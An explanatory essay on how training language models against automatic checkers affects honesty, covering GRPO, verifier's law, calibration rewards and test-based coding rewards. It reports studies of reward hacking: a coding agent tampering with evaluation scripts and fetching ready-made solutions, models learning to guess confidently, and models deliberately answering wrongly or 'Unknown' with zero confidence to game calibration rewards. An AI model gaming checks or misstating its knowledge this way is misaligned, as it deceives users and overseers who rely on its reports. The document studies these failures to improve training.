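# Which AI claims can be checked cheaply, and what that does to trained honesty

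## How models are trained against checkers, and what makes a claim cheap to check

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, using a computer program that scores their answers. The program may run code against tests or compare a number with an answer key. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it on examples of good answers. They then use RLVR, in which the model answers questions and is adjusted based on its scores. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, call RLVR the method of choice for bringing out a model's ability to reason.

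Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs questions whose answers a program can check. Arithmetic offers an endless supply of them, history offers some, and personal decisions, such as whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, offer almost none. A model answers all three kinds of question in similarly fluent prose, and most users can't check the answers themselves. It therefore matters whether a model trained with these checks also tells the truth when no program can check its answer.

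### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

*Tulu 3* (2024), a technical report on a family of open models, named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards." Each training step starts with a question whose answer the developers already know. The model writes several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly by chance. A checker, meaning any procedure that scores answers automatically, gives each one a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make answers with high rewards slightly more likely and the rest slightly less likely. Developers repeat this many thousands of times.

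In *Tulu 3* the reward v(x, y) for an answer y to a question x was 10 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Training pushed the model to maximise the average of

v(x, y) − β · KL(model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from that of the model before this stage, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty has a practical purpose, since runs that drifted further usually ended with lower average scores across the whole set of evaluations. The training material came to roughly 30,000 prompts. About half were school and competition mathematics problems, and the other half were instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a word limit.

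Many later systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) traces it to the DeepSeekMath paper, which used it to reduce the resources needed for training. Older algorithms train a second network to estimate the expected score on each question. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) explains. It takes an answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation (*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Suppose a model writes eight answers, and two are correct and earn 1 while six are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so training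 pushes the model toward each correct answer with a weight of 1.73 and away from each wrong one with a weight of 0.58. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The checker's score depends on very little of what the model writes. In its GRPO runs, *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) scored an answer 1 if the correct number appeared anywhere in it as a standalone number, and 0 otherwise. The model's working, how certain it sounded and any claim to have double-checked did not affect the score. Taken literally, the rule would also give a 1 to an answer that listed twenty candidate numbers, including the right one.

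Models can learn just as narrowly from such a reward. The smaller *Tulu 3* model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, and from 81.1 to 82.4 on a test of following instructions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, it fell from 56.1 to 55.0. The larger model's TruthfulQA score also fell, from 67.9 to 67.6. These drops are small and nobody designed the runs to study honesty, but they give no sign that training that improves arithmetic also improves truthfulness.

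### Graders that predict approval

Much of RLVR's machinery comes from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. This reward model then scores answers during training. Verma writes that preference tuning teaches "taste against a learned judge", while RLVR trains a model against a program such as a unit test.

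A reward model predicts whether raters will approve of an answer, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. If raters tend to like confident, well-organised answers, a confident wrong answer can outscore a hesitant right one. A test suite scores code by running it, so confidence and organisation don't affect the score. The *Tulu 3* team found that adding the reward model's scores to the checker's made training noisier, and that using the checker alone gave better results.

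The judge falls between the program and the reward model. It is a language model that grades answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In Plesner and colleagues' set-up, the judge gives a yes or no on each criterion, each criterion has a positive or negative weight, and the reward is the weighted sum divided by the total of the positive weights. Developers can use a judge on medical or legal questions that have no answer key, and it can be cheap. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133.20 with the most expensive judge whose cost they list and $0.08 with the cheapest. A small model trained with a judge costing $0.45 scored 0.45 on a mixed set of medical questions, compared with 0.46 for one trained with Grok 4.20, a strong and expensive model. But when the small model's original version served as a cheap judge, the trained model ended up worse than before training, even though that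 judge had agreed fairly well with the reference judges.

Cost is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to scoring answers. But the reference judges in that experiment were also language models, as Plesner and colleagues stress, so agreement with them does not establish that an answer is true. Scores that are both cheap and tied to the facts are still scarce.

### Four things that go by the name of honesty

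A checker that compares answers with a key rewards a model for being right. People who ask for an honest model usually also want it to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. They want it to admit when it does not know and to report truthfully what it did, such as whether it ran the tests or opened the document it cites.

Honesty here means that what a model says matches what it has grounds to believe, including how sure it is and what it actually did. This is different from being correct. Suppose a coding assistant correctly guesses from an error message why a program crashes, then writes that it reproduced the crash and confirmed the fix. It ran nothing, so the report is dishonest even though the diagnosis is right. Now suppose someone asks a different model when a certain bridge opened. It answers 1931, adds that it is going from memory,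 and puts its confidence at about 60%. The bridge opened in 1932, but the answer is still honest if the model is right about six times in ten when it speaks this way.

Research on models supports this separation. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer is not always a random guess, because models also reproduce common human misconceptions. Calibration and the admission of ignorance also vary separately. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) told models to report a confidence of zero whenever they declined to answer. Some complied, while others declined but stated high confidence. The models differed far more in whether they followed this instruction than in how well their confidence matched their accuracy on the questions they answered.

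A model can be highly accurate and still be unwilling to abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested leading models of the time on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. The models almost never declined to answer, even when the prompt warned of severe penalties for mistakes. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that a prompt cannot override training that rewards any answer over no answer.

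### Verifier's law

In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei offered an influential explanation of why some claims have good checkers and others do not. His *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the observation that doing a task and checking it can take vastly different amounts of effort. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Engineers may need years to build a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Other tasks take about as much effort to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less means adding them again, and checking someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but it would take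 years to learn whether it benefits people.

The law itself holds that tasks become easier to train AI on the easier they are to check: ease of training is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei breaks "verifiable" into five properties:

1. Agreed truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
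5. Graded reward: it is easy to rank solutions from worse to better, beyond a bare pass or fail.

With all five in place, Wei argues, a network can take many learning steps, and each step carries a lot of information. An example is the search for the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. Google's AlphaEvolve worked on this problem by proposing solutions, measuring them and trying again.

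How easy a claim is to check also depends partly on what people have prepared in advance. A competition problem is laborious to check from scratch but trivial with the answer key. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, but with a good set of test cases you can check most of it quickly. In both cases, someone does the slow work once, and every later check reuses it. Wei notes that this has a limit. If the request is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous players would help, but it would omit many correct answers, which would still need looking up.

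This law is loose. "Proportional" isn't meant literally, and the main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, which are a selected sample because a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular. Wei makes this point about popularity but doesn't conclude that it weakens the evidence. Measurements do show, however, that checking can be easier than solving. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) used models both to solve problems and to check solutions, and found them better at checking, relative to their success at solving, on sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Checking the product of two matrices offered no comparable shortcut. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that in tasks requiring long web searches, confirming a candidate answer usually took fewer tool calls than finding one, and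 that the gap widened as tasks got harder.

Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, arrived at a similar list from practice: an AI can train on a task if it can start over, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Wei does not name the need to start over, which is easily met in sudoku but seriously limits training on anything that happens only once, such as an election.

Claims about the same subject can differ in how hard they are to check. The essay *LLM verification* (2025) classes "this code passes this test" as easy to check and "this code fulfils its specification" as hard, though both are about the same code. A coding model trains on the first kind of claim, although its users mostly care about the second.

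### Two more properties that matter for honesty

Wei's five properties describe how well a model can learn from a check, but not what the check can prove. A failed test proves that a program is wrong, while a passed test proves only that the program behaved correctly on the inputs tested. A proof checker is a program that goes through every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the theorem holds, but if it rejects the proof, the theorem may still be true and have a different proof. An answer key can confirm or refute an answer, but it covers only the final answer. If a forecast gave rain a 70% chance, one rainy afternoon can't confirm or refute it.

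Much of what a model says about its own work is a claim that something is absent, such as "no bugs remain" or "no source contradicts the summary." A commenter on a 2022 debate about checking, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, observes that a specific problem is usually easy to verify once somebody points it out, while the claim that there are no problems is much harder to verify. A grader can penalize "I found no errors" if an error turns up, but otherwise it can't distinguish a careful search from no search and gives both the same reward.

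The other missing property is resistance to influence by the model. "A proof checker cannot be flattered," as *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) puts it. A reward model or a judge reads text that the model has chosen, so a persuasive falsehood can get the same reward as a plain truth. Persuasion doesn't affect test suites, but a coding agent often works on the same computer as its tests. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, reviewed one of its agents' attempts at training tasks. The agent had tampered with the evaluation scripts in 8.25% of attempts and retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.32%. The team had already hardened the environment, and attempts with tampering succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Attempts that retrieved a solution succeeded 72% of the time, so training, which rewarded success, would tend to strengthen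 that behavior.

According to the Qwen Team, a good check should scale, be faithful to what the user wanted, and stay robust when a model is trained to pass it. Unit tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they test only a small part of what users want. Model judges also scale well and are more faithful, but a strong model can exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them to check at scale.

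### Is checking easier than producing?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking is not always easier than producing, although Wei's examples might suggest that it is. The belief that checking is easier draws support from computer science, where NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers think that some of those solutions are hard to find. But a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so Wentworth argues that NP shows only that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anybody can write such a program, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

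Several readers replied that the example compares unlike things. The halting programs that are trivial to write are those without loops, and these are also trivial to check. Checking becomes hopeless only if the checker must handle every program that anyone might submit, and one commenter concludes that "the problem is adversarial inputs". The same commenter offers what may be a better example. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but verifying that a given number is the product of exactly two primes requires factoring it. A cooperative producer could still supply the two primes, which would make the check quick. Another reader makes the more general point that a checker can demand evidence along with the answer and send back anything it cannot follow.

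Wentworth accepts that the trouble comes from an adversary, possibly an implicit one, but draws a more pessimistic conclusion. An adversary looks for exactly the cases that seem fine to the checker, so the checker will not know to send them back. He says reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem.

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, in which he attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, the view that verification is generally easy. Some commenters deny that Christiano holds this view. One objects that Wentworth has switched claims, since a buyer may well miss a refrigerator's flaws, but noticing them would still be easier than building a better refrigerator. The objection is fair for delegation, where the alternative to checking someone's work is doing it yourself.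 It helps less with training, where a checker has to run on huge numbers of answers, so each check must take few resources in absolute terms. Wei's conditions of speed and scale are absolute in this sense. Wentworth also cannot write down what would make one refrigerator the best by his own long-term values, so even a very fast program would have no criterion to check against.

The reply about adversaries is convincing for halting programs but much less so for models in training, because training supplies an adversary even when nobody intends harm. The model produces many answers, and the algorithm reinforces those that pass the tests, including any that pass only because of a gap in them. *The Verification Horizon* claims that for coding agents the old asymmetry has reversed, and that reliable checking is now harder than producing a plausible solution. Checking can also be hard without an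 adversary. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, considers research tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. It argues that errors on such tasks would escape notice even if the AI doing the research had no wish to deceive. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* ranks work that pushes a measurable number up as the easiest research to evaluate, followed by ordinary experimental science and then conceptual work, which can be tested mainly by having people think about it.

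### Five kinds of claim compared

A check can be missing because information is missing or because there is nothing settled to check against. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, turns this into a formula. Let R* be the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves. The remainder splits in two:

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

Here δ_r is uncertainty that more information could remove, and δ_u is uncertainty about matters that have no fixed answer. Both terms are zero for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code. A search can remove the uncertainty in factual questions, which have only δ_r, but not the δ_u in open-ended advice. The formula doesn't include the effort of checking, so a proof with δ_r = δ_u = 0 may still take experts months to check by hand.

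Other classifications are similar. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that factual and computational answers can be measured cleanly but aesthetic ones cannot. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) contrasts mathematics and programming with creative writing and healthcare, where checking may require subjective judgment or an expert.

No domain does well on all seven properties. Coding here means code that a test suite scores. Mathematics means a final answer that a program compares with a key, and factual recall means a short answer that a program compares with a list of accepted ones. A forecast is a stated probability that can't be scored until the outcome is known. A human rater, a reward model or a judge scores value judgments.

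| Property | Coding | Mathematics | Factual recall | Forecasting | Value judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | On stated requirements | Yes | Mostly | Once the event resolves | Often none |
| Speed | Seconds to minutes | Seconds | Seconds | Days to years | Seconds by model, longer by person |
| Scale | High | High | High | Only as events resolve | High by model, low by expert |
| Low noise | Gaps in the tests | Very little noise | Key omits some valid answers | Chance affects each outcome | Raters disagree |
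| Graded reward | Share of tests passed | Usually right or wrong | Usually right or wrong | Yes, from the probability | Yes, from ratings or rubrics |
| Confirms or refutes | Refutes, rarely confirms | Both, for the final answer | Both, within the key's coverage | Neither, from one event | Neither, beyond factual premises |
| Open to the model's influence | Yes, if tests are within reach | Hardly | Hardly | Rarely | Yes, through persuasion |

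## Why rewarding only right answers teaches guessing

When a model answers a factual question, a checker that compares the answer with a key usually awards 1 point for a match and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer therefore scores the same as "I don't know." A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher average score than "I don't know."

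When only right answers earn reward, GRPO can train a model to guess. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question beyond its knowledge, seven of them "I don't know" and one a lucky guess. The guess scores 1 and the rest score 0, so the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Training then pushes the model toward the guess with a weight of 2.65 and away from each "I don't know" with a weight of 0.38. If the guess had been wrong, all eight answers would have scored 0 and the model would not have learned anything from them. Wrong guesses therefore don't offset the lucky ones, and over many such questions the model develops a stronger habit of guessing.

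In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who bluff on exams that don't penalize wrong answers. They imagine Model A, which signals when it is unsure and never makes things up, and Model B, which is similar but always guesses when unsure. Model B scores higher on any benchmark that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Developers use such benchmarks to choose between models and training methods, so guessing can spread even if no training run rewards it directly.

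A follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

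Kalai and colleagues also explain why models produce so many falsehoods in the first place. A model that learns to predict text can pick up spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. Under idealised assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong after this first stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach it to abstain on those questions, but a reward that gives no credit for abstaining doesn't encourage this.

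If training rewards only right answers, we can expect a model to abstain less often, but we can't predict how sure it will sound when it answers, because "September 30, but I'm guessing" gets the same reward as "September 30."

### A penalty for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Answering then earns, on average,

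p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 3 the average is 4p − 3, so answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%, and a penalty of 0 brings back the rule under which every guess is worthwhile. The threshold is much older than language models. Chow derived it in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it.

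No single penalty L suits every question. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, while an invented capacity limit for an elevator could do a lot. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess freely when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when they do. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below the zero they would have got by always answering "I don't know".

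The same experiment shows how scoring affects what developers adopt. The team had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This precaution lowered scores under ordinary accuracy scoring, because it removed some right answers along with the wrong ones, but it raised every model's score under the stated penalties.

### What RLVR does to refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much less often models abstain after reinforcement finetuning. They trained four open models (three Qwen2.5 and one Llama 3.1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters) on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with answer keys. To test the models, they had OpenAI's o3-mini make such problems unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary number or the question itself. Each prompt told the model to reply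 "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

RLVR training cut refusals of unanswerable problems by more than 80% in some cases. On a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, one Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or less. None of the four had refused often before training, so the habit that RLVR removed was already weak.

To fix this, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. Refusals on the human-written set rose to between 79% and 85% for the three larger models. The smallest model rose only to 4%, and learned to refuse only when the share of unanswerable problems was raised to 30%. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics usually dropped by a few points, but the Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on one small set of competition problems.

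The new reward still gives no credit for admitting ignorance about a question that has an answer. Let u be the model's estimate of the chance that a problem is unanswerable, and p its chance of being right if the problem is answerable. The expected reward is u for refusing and (1 − u)p for answering. When the problem is clearly answerable, u is zero and a blind guess is still the best policy. The training teaches models to spot defective questions, which is useful but narrower than recognizing what they don't know. Its labels are also imperfect. When two of the researchers reviewed a sample of o3-mini's rewrites, about 13% had failed.

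Training on mathematics alone also made the models refuse questions outside mathematics. On SelfAware, a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, one Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 1% to 94%, another's from 9% to 99%, and Llama's from 1% to 70%. But all five sets of answerable questions in the study tested mathematics, so the experiment cannot rule out that the models had begun to refuse factual questions of every kind, which would also raise their refusal rates on SelfAware.

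### Abstentions that turn into higher scores

If a model guesses instead of abstaining, some of its guesses will be right, so its accuracy will rise even though it has learned nothing new. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains part of the reported progress from RLVR, and that other parts come from unequal numbers of attempts and from test questions that had leaked into training data.

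Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length left 63. On the questions that both answered, accuracy was 17.4% before this training and 17.1% after. The 14-billion-parameter model went from 1,136 unanswered questions to 103, and its accuracy on the questions it answered both times fell from 12.5% to 10.0%.

Two other results in the same comparison complicate the case against RLVR. Models that had learned to reason by supervised training, which means imitating worked examples, gave up abstaining to almost the same degree, leaving 102 questions unanswered at the smaller size and 76 at the larger. They had imitated DeepSeek-R1, itself trained with reinforcement learning, so they may have copied its willingness to answer. DeepSeek-R1 left only 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3,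 but its accuracy on questions both models attempted also rose, from 27.5% to 34.6%, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. A fall in abstention is therefore a reason to re-examine a reported gain, but the gain may still be real. Tu and colleagues ask researchers to publish three figures beside every accuracy score: how often the model abstained, how accurate it was on questions that both models attempted, and how well calibrated it was.

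### What RLVR does to confidence

Models trained with a reward for correctness alone tend to be overconfident, although in theory such a reward doesn't push calibration in any particular direction. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B through GRPO training on mathematics. The model's average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on problems it got wrong. The variance of its confidence also fell, from 0.006 to about 0.001, so users can't rely on its confidence to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

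Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared RLVR with supervised training on multiple-choice questions and content moderation. They took as confidence the probability that the model assigned to the option it chose, without asking it to state a number. They then measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For Qwen3-8B on a test of common sense, the results were:

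| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 80.5% | 16.8 points |
| Supervised | 81.3% | 6.0 points |
| RLVR with GRPO | 83.8% | 14.8 points |

Here the model was overconfident before RLVR and remained so afterward. Its calibration improved slightly, mostly because accuracy rose while confidence stayed near 100%.

To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question from the original models. In at least 94% of the samples, the chosen option had a probability above 0.99, whether or not it was correct. GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the samples, and hesitant answers almost never appeared. The team then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that was taken from another question and led to a different option. The model switched to that option in more than 92% of cases, again with near certainty.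 The probability apparently measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option, and has little to do with whether the reasoning is good.

Two differences somewhat weaken the comparison as evidence about honesty. The supervised models picked an option without reasoning first, so their better calibration may come as much from the missing reasoning as from the training method. A probability inside the network is also different from a claim that a user reads. Still, neither study gives any sign that rewarding correct answers teaches a model to express doubt.

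### A reward for stated confidence

Developers can ask the model to state its confidence and include that number in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

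c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows both incentives. The model does best by stating q = p, because any other number lowers its expected score by (q − p)². Its expected score is then p², which rises with p, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. At p = 0.7, stating 70% confidence averages 0.49, while claiming complete certainty averages 0.40. If the model can choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance, and it states its confidence honestly, the expected scores are 0.36 and 0.09.

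Under RLCR, a model can still gain slightly by guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence. But RLCR removes the advantage of presenting the guess as knowledge. Both terms of the reward need a checker that can tell whether the answer was right, so RLCR can't reward claims that no program can check.

### Confidence reward hacking

Rewarding calibration alone, with no reward for being right, can score a deliberately wrong answer above an honest attempt. Suppose the reward is −(q − c)², where q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence. An honest model with probability p of being right expects −p(1 − p), or −0.21 at p = 0.7. A model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, gets 0, the highest possible score, because its confidence matches the outcome exactly.

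Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and demonstrate it in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on four sets of mathematics and reading questions. When they rewarded only the Brier score, accuracy fell to practically zero on all four. The same happened with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule.

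Adding a payment for correctness helps only if the payment is large enough. Suppose developers double the weight of the Brier term. An honest model then expects p − 2p(1 − p), which equals p(2p − 1) and is negative whenever p is below one half. On every question where the model has less than an even chance, a deliberate failure with zero confidence pays better than an honest attempt. Tan and colleagues tested this on reading questions from which they had sometimes removed the relevant passages:

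| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier term (RLCR) | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier term | 53% | 23% | 10% |

Accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as the formula predicts. With the same doubled weight, accuracy fell almost to zero on one dataset of difficult mathematics problems but hardly changed on an easier one.

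Some of the models that had learned this trick answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. They had a fair chance of answering some of those questions correctly but had learned not to try, so "Unknown" understated what they could answer. A reader would still take it for modesty, and it is perfectly calibrated by the usual measures. Like a reward for accuracy, a reward for calibration can therefore train a model to misstate its knowledge, in this case by claiming too little instead of too much.

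RLCR is safe from this trick because p² is never negative. Tan and colleagues prove which other rewards share this property. Some of these rewards penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. They find that trained models mostly lean toward the error that their reward penalises less. Rewarding correctness alone generally left models the most overconfident.

### RLCR inside and outside its training subject

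Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B. In one set of runs, they trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. In another set, they trained it on mathematics. They then tested each model on its own subject and several others, asking it to state its confidence in each answer. They measured calibration error on a scale from 0 to 1.

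| Trained on | Method | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error, same subject | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | No training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
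| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the subject used for training, RLCR scored less than one percentage point below ordinary RLVR in accuracy and removed most of the calibration error. RLVR also reduced calibration error on that subject, while raising accuracy by 17 to 23 points. On other subjects, RLVR raised accuracy much less and made calibration worse than before training. RLCR's calibration error on those subjects was roughly half of RLVR's.

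Most of this improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. Teaching the mathematics model beforehand to write better analyses, using 500 worked examples, reduced its error on other subjects to 0.18, but its accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, below where it had started.

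The other subjects were trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science, and either mathematics or HotpotQA, whichever the model had not trained on. Every one of these test sets has an answer key, so the experiment shows that calibration carries over from one kind of checkable question to another, but it did not test questions without a key. Even on checkable questions, the remaining errors are large. An error of 0.21 means that stated confidence missed actual accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

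### Training for every threshold at once

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that one of the two remedies, RLCR and the penalty for wrong answers, follows from the other. They first tried the penalty, using the scheme of Kalai and colleagues as a training method. For each training problem, they picked a threshold t at random, told the model to answer only if it was more than t confident, and deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This failed. The model learned to refuse more often in general, but the threshold had little effect on when it refused. It refused too much even at t = 0, where a wrong answer loses no points.

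Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence instead, and left the decision to a simple rule: show the answer if the confidence reaches the user's threshold, and withhold it otherwise. They rewarded the model with its average score over all possible thresholds, after rescaling the scores so that they stayed between −1 and 1. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, this average works out to

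2qc − q² = c − (q − c)²

which is the RLCR reward. A model that maximises it is preparing for users with every degree of tolerance for error, and the users can set the threshold afterward without retraining.

The team trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, calibration error was 0.03 with the new reward, compared with 0.22 after ordinary RLVR. Accuracy was also slightly higher with the new reward, at 76% compared with 71%. On a much harder set of problems, the trained model's calibration error was 0.18, close to the 0.16 of GPT-5, a far larger model.

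Wu and colleagues also tested their math-trained model on SimpleQA, without any training on factual questions. The original model answered 6% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 0.82, meaning it was almost always sure of its answers even though most were wrong. Training on mathematics cut the error to 0.46 and left accuracy at 6%. The model also became better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge, and describe the result as on par with leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was similar, at 0.45, but Grok 4's was 0.31 and GPT-5's was 0.10.

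The comparison also makes the small model look better than it is. A program that gave every answer a confidence of 6% would have had almost no calibration error on this test. An error of 0.46 suggests that the trained model's confidence still averaged roughly 50%, even though 94% of its answers were wrong.

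## Coding: tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right

Developers grade a program by running it on inputs for which they know the right output. The reward is usually 1 if the program passes every test, or the share of tests that it passes. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python exercises. The exercise asks for the nth term of an arithmetic progression, a series of numbers that starts at a and grows by d each time. The right formula is a + (n − 1)·d. Changing one constant gives a + (n − 2)·d, and a single test proves that version wrong, because it returns 7 instead of 9 for a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2.

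A test with d = 0 would miss the error, because both formulas then return a. Tests with other values would catch it. But for any list of inputs, someone could write a program that returns the right output for those inputs and the wrong output for all others.

Even a perfect set of tests would check only what the program returns. The exercise doesn't specify whether the first term is number 1 or number 0. The reference solution supplied with it counts from 1, so a user who counts from 0 would get the wrong term from a program that passes every test. A program can also pass by looking up a thousand stored answers where one line of code would do, which makes it hard to read and change. A web form can process every ordinary entry correctly and still run a command that an attacker types into it. And if the user asked for a function, clear error messages and a manual, tests of the function can't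 show that the other two are missing.

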